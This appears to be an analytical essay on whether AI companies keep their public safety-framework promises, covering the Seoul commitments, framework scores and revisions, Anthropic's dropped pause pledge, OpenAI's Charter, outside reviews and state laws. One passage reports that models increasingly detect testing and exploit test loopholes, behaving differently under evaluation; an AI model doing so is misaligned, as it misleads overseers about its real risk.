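Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company's framework should also set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and explain what the company will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. They may change their approach as the science develops, but they promised to be open about any changes and explain them.

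The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had sixteen company signatories at first and twenty by 7 February 2025, when the government added new names. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed, so their safety frameworks can't be credited to the commitments. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks.

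Most of the new frameworks appeared close to the deadline. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the twelve companies had announced their frameworks in 2025, so at least seven must have done so between January and March. xAI published a draft on 10 February. This timing is better evidence that a promise affected what companies did than anything in the White House study, because the companies acted when they had said they would. They may also have been preparing for regulation, but California did not pass its frontier AI law until that September.

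No other company seems to have joined them since. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had twelve companies in December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found the same number in September 2026. The list names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM has published only a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung only a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

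*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts all eight companies as having failed to honour the commitment. The commitments concern "frontier" AI, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company with no such model could argue that it had nothing to publish. That argument is plausible for Samsung but less convincing for Mistral, which two months before the summit had described its open models as the most capable. Zhipu's chief executive said in a UK government press release at the time that "it is imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures".

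### Publishing a framework, having a good one and following it

Suppose a company publishes a framework in which it promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that is too dangerous. The company has kept its promise to publish, but the framework is good only if readers can tell what "too dangerous" means and who decides. The company follows the framework only if it calls off a launch when the model does badly on the test, even a week before the launch date.

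SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment of what the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

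Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that the frameworks don't define measurably. Many companies reserve the right to decide later, using phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as important as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could tell the board if the company was breaking its own policy.

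A company could reasonably reply that aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria are also partly SaferAI's own, because Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the report, was the lead author of the proposal behind them.

Neither reply addresses another of their results. They combined the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. Suppose one company scores 60% for its thresholds and nothing for its audits, while another scores the reverse. If the two criteria count equally, each company scores 30% overall, but either could reach 60% by copying the other. A company can't easily call a practice unrealistic when a competitor has already committed to it. The combined framework still falls well short of SaferAI's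 standard, probably partly because the whole industry is missing a great deal and partly because the standard requires things nobody yet knows how to do.

### How the frameworks have changed

A score describes one version of a framework, and companies keep revising their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions from seven companies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

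The same revisions also added 173 new commitments. If these additions count as changes, weakenings make up just under half of the total. Counting commitments also doesn't measure whether a new promise makes up for a lost one, since a promise to publish a report every six months, for example, doesn't replace a promise to stop.

Seven of the companies revised their frameworks, and six of them published some account of the changes, such as a list or a blog post. Zhu also examined eight of these accounts and found that for 64% of the significant changes, a reader could not tell from the account what had happened to the commitment. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to continue enabling "external research and government access" to its models. The next version made this discretionary, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions it. Meta was more open about a larger retreat,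 stating in its list that it had changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

The seventh company, xAI, published no account of any of its four revisions. This appears to break the promise made at Seoul to give public reasons for changes, and it is one of the few apparent breaches that an outsider can identify from published documents alone.

Zhu worked alone, and no second person checked the classifications. He relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models to classify the changes, although Anthropic's policy was among the documents. Leaving out Anthropic's revisions lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

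### Evidence that companies follow their frameworks

There is far less evidence about whether companies do what their frameworks say. The best evidence that they do comes from 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The companies could have read these ambiguous results in their own favour, but they took on the extra security and monitoring instead. They also released the models, so these cases don't show whether a company would hold one back.

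Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access.

A company could also follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves differently in a test than in use, the company may wrongly conclude that the model is below the framework's threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this mistake from a broken promise, though some companies now let independent reviewers examine their evidence.

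### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent comparison is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports which companies answered the institute's survey.

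| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

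The overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen since the previous edition, in December 2025, and only Meta's had risen. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to certain dangers, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts".

The publisher also organises open letters and campaigns for AI regulation, so it is not neutral. Several of its reviewers are campaigners too. David Krueger initiated the extinction statement, Stuart Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Reviewers with other views might well have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed.

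The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their grades. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first, and the top three in the White House study were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But all three assessments rely mainly on what companies disclose, so a company that discloses a lot could outrank a more careful one that discloses little. In the Index, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's grade. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he is not a neutral source.

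A low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so neither had promised there to publish a framework. Zhang and colleagues report that both companies did sign a Chinese industry alliance's commitments in December 2024, which include safety assessments before release. Z.ai did sign at Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it has still not published a framework. Z.ai's D− for frameworks largely reflects Chinese regulation.

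Mistral, which also signed at Seoul, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts. It said that its customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral has a point about some safeguards, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computers. But it could publish a safety framework and still keep its models open, as Meta did in time for the Paris summit.

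## What makes a public promise binding

An AI company can promise at no cost to halt work on a dangerous model, but keeping the promise could be very expensive. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome, as when two friends agree by phone where to meet. Rival AI companies have less reason to believe each other, because even a company that intends to race gains if its promise persuades the others to pause.

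People and companies can make a promise binding by arranging a penalty for breaking it or by making it impossible to break. For example, a company could deposit $200 million with a trustee, who would give the money away if the company released a model that had failed an outside safety test. Most AI companies' promises start without any such penalty and become harder to break as employees, customers and officials come to rely on them.

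### When a self-interested company keeps its promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if keeping it costs less (C) than the chance of getting caught breaking it (p) times the resulting loss (L), or C < p × L.

Suppose holding back a risky model would cost a company $100 million, and being caught releasing it after promising not to would cost $120 million. If the chance of detection is 50%, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company releases the model. If the chance is 90%, the expected cost is $108 million, so the company holds the model back. Keeping the promise becomes the less expensive choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 83%.

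Better detection isn't enough to make every promise binding. If holding the model back would cost $150 million, the company would release it even if it knew it would be caught. This is a particular problem for promises to pause, because a pause costs the most when customers most want the new model.

The company could also withdraw its promise openly. Suppose the criticism would cost it $70 million. If the chance of detection is 50%, breaking the promise secretly is still cheapest, at $60 million. If the chance is 90%, withdrawing the promise is cheapest, at $70 million compared with $100 million for keeping it. In this example, closer monitoring leads the company to withdraw its promise openly instead of breaking it secretly, but it doesn't lead the company to pause.

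The model leaves out conscience, though some managers will keep a promise at a loss because they gave their word. It also leaves out employees, who may resign or refuse to work on a release, though one could count this as part of what a company loses by breaking its promise. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Habit matters too, since staff who always run a safety test before a launch may not recalculate its value each time.

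### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. If its models' capabilities outran its ability to meet the required safeguards, Anthropic would stop scaling them up, delay their release, or both.

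Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

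| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Explain the risks and the decision in a report; delay is mandatory only in certain cases that depend on rivals |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection of model weights against state-backed thieves | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
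| Plans for future safeguards | Further safety levels, largely undefined | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments |
| Overall risk | No regular report covering all public models | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The old promise was already partly conditional, but the exception appeared only in a footnote. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, that the exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

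Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected, so it could not use them to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. Governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research institute RAND called one level of security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

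Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The promise was meant to make the company careful, but this incentive could have made its risk assessments less honest.

Anthropic's record fits the simple condition fairly well. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and dropped the requirements it expected to be much more expensive. But this doesn't show that money was the motive. Managers who cared only about safety and thought pausing unilaterally would do harm might have made the same choices.

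### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's employees told people about the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

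Odysseus had also ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied, but nobody outside Anthropic had the power to refuse when the company wanted to change its policy. The policy's text had always allowed revisions, and Hubinger maintains that the quoted comment was about where the policy set its limits, not a claim that they would never change.

Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the promise when they decided whether to support Anthropic or work there, and that the company benefited from their trust. Others, including Ruben Bloom, saw a pattern. Employees told Bloom in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After that assurance failed, Bloom heard that the scaling policy was the reason to trust the company.

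Anthropic's policy gave it the right to change the pause rule, and the company deserves credit for announcing the change openly instead of secretly breaking the rule. But senior staff had encouraged people to treat the assurance it withdrew as firm, so the complaint that it broke a promise is largely fair. Mowshowitz calls the rewrite a breach, but thinks admitting it in advance was much better than silently breaking the policy.

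Even some of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main defence is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

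This is plausible if the rivals are more careless and would ignore the pause. Williams and Freund accept that the underlying problem is real, but point out that a pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while defending a release would attract less attention.

The defence also has no obvious limit, because every company can believe it is more responsible than its competitors. If they all reason this way, none of them pauses, however dangerous their models become. Mowshowitz expects competitors' behaviour to serve as a nearly universal excuse.

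On balance, Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already doubted it would ever pause. They worry more that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports.

### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not appear to require. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

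*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release rather than to the start of its training. The difference matters because a company that starts training late might still release the model on time.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous, although other news also affects a single morning's trading. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week delay and a higher share price seem to fall short of that, but they show that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it.

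### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI and to start assisting it. This promise is more demanding than Anthropic's old policy, but OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so even the trigger of a better-than-even chance of success within two years is open to dispute.

Suppose Anthropic announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that its own chance was 65%, so Anthropic was not ahead. It could also dispute the forecast, or argue that Anthropic did not share its values or take enough care. OpenAI's leaders would be judging a rival while deciding whether to give up their own business. They would therefore have the most to lose from keeping the promise when it applied, which is also when an outsider would find it hardest to prove a breach.

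The decision would presumably involve the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors who sit on both boards are poorly placed to judge independently, even if they take the non-profit's mission seriously.

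It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with the principles that Altman published in April 2026, and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, whereas the Charter had warned of a "competitive race". OpenAI could settle the question by stating whether the promise is still in force.

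OpenAI's legal duties may be harder to abandon than its Charter. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign, argues that OpenAI's articles of incorporation create a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. Officials could rely on that duty even if OpenAI removed the Charter from its website, but the duty doesn't specifically require OpenAI to help a competitor.

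If Anthropic and OpenAI were level in the race to build AGI, neither company's promise would require it to slow down. Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety case, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI promised to stop competing if somebody else was about to build AGI first.

### Precise terms

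A precise promise makes a breach easier to detect, but the science may not be good enough to support that precision. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

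Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. AI also crosses it if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

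Under this definition, AI could do much of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim. But applying the definition requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without automation, and Anthropic makes that estimate itself.

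### Outside reviews

Outside reviewers could make it more likely that a broken promise becomes known. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework. These reviews don't judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promised only one easy test a year could pass every review.

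Without such reviews, outsiders mostly depend on companies to disclose their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small ones from its first year under the policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but few outsiders could have discovered the lapses themselves.

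Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. But reviews cost money and can expose secrets. One study they cite found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A careless review could also give people false confidence.

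How binding a public promise is depends heavily on what happens to the results of a compliance review. In the least demanding arrangement Homewood and colleagues consider, a company acknowledges that a review took place and delays no work because of it. The directors may learn of a breach, but customers and rivals won't. In the most demanding one, the company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in key areas.

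Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, covering only its procedural compliance. A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without deciding whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get an independent opinion on the conclusions if the report covers a model above the automation threshold and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request one at other times.

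OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the company in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may find dangers that a check of procedures would miss, but examining a model does not check every promise the company has made about it.

### Notice and conditional promises

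Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and list what changed. This prevents secret changes but gives nobody time to object. A rule requiring 90 days' notice would let employees, customers and legislators respond before the old promise lapsed, making the promise harder to withdraw. The company could still abolish the notice rule unless another body had to agree.

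Anthropic now makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, it will match their overall standard and delay its own models until it meets that standard. It will also make a significant effort to match any single safeguard that works better than its own and costs about the same, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

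Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' overall standard depends on what they have already achieved, not on whether they make the same pledge. If every company made this promise, each could wait for the others without breaking it. The promise would still help once most companies had become careful, because any that lagged would then have to catch up.

Anthropic's other recent plans show how much less a company can promise when it acts alone. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try out a wait of 14 days.

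### Laws that enforce published frameworks

Legislation can make a company's framework enforceable even if its managers later regret adopting it. Three sets of rules require or encourage frontier companies to publish frameworks.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
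| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which regulators have been able to enforce against these companies since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's fine would barely change the calculation in the earlier example. It would raise the company's loss if caught from $120 million to $121 million. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from breaking the promise would be $60.5 million, still less than the $100 million cost of keeping it. The law's protection for whistleblowers could matter more if it raised the chance of detection to 90%, because the expected loss would then be $108.9 million. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. With the same $120 million loss of business and a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss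 would be $210 million, although regulators might well impose less than the maximum.

These laws apply only to a company's current framework. California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not require the company to keep that promise. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that regulators may not be able to enforce.

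The White House accord of September 2026 has even less force. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding".

Congress could strengthen the state laws or override them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Amodei also thinks companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Under such a liability rule, if a company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run, an injured person's lawyer could use that as evidence of carelessness.
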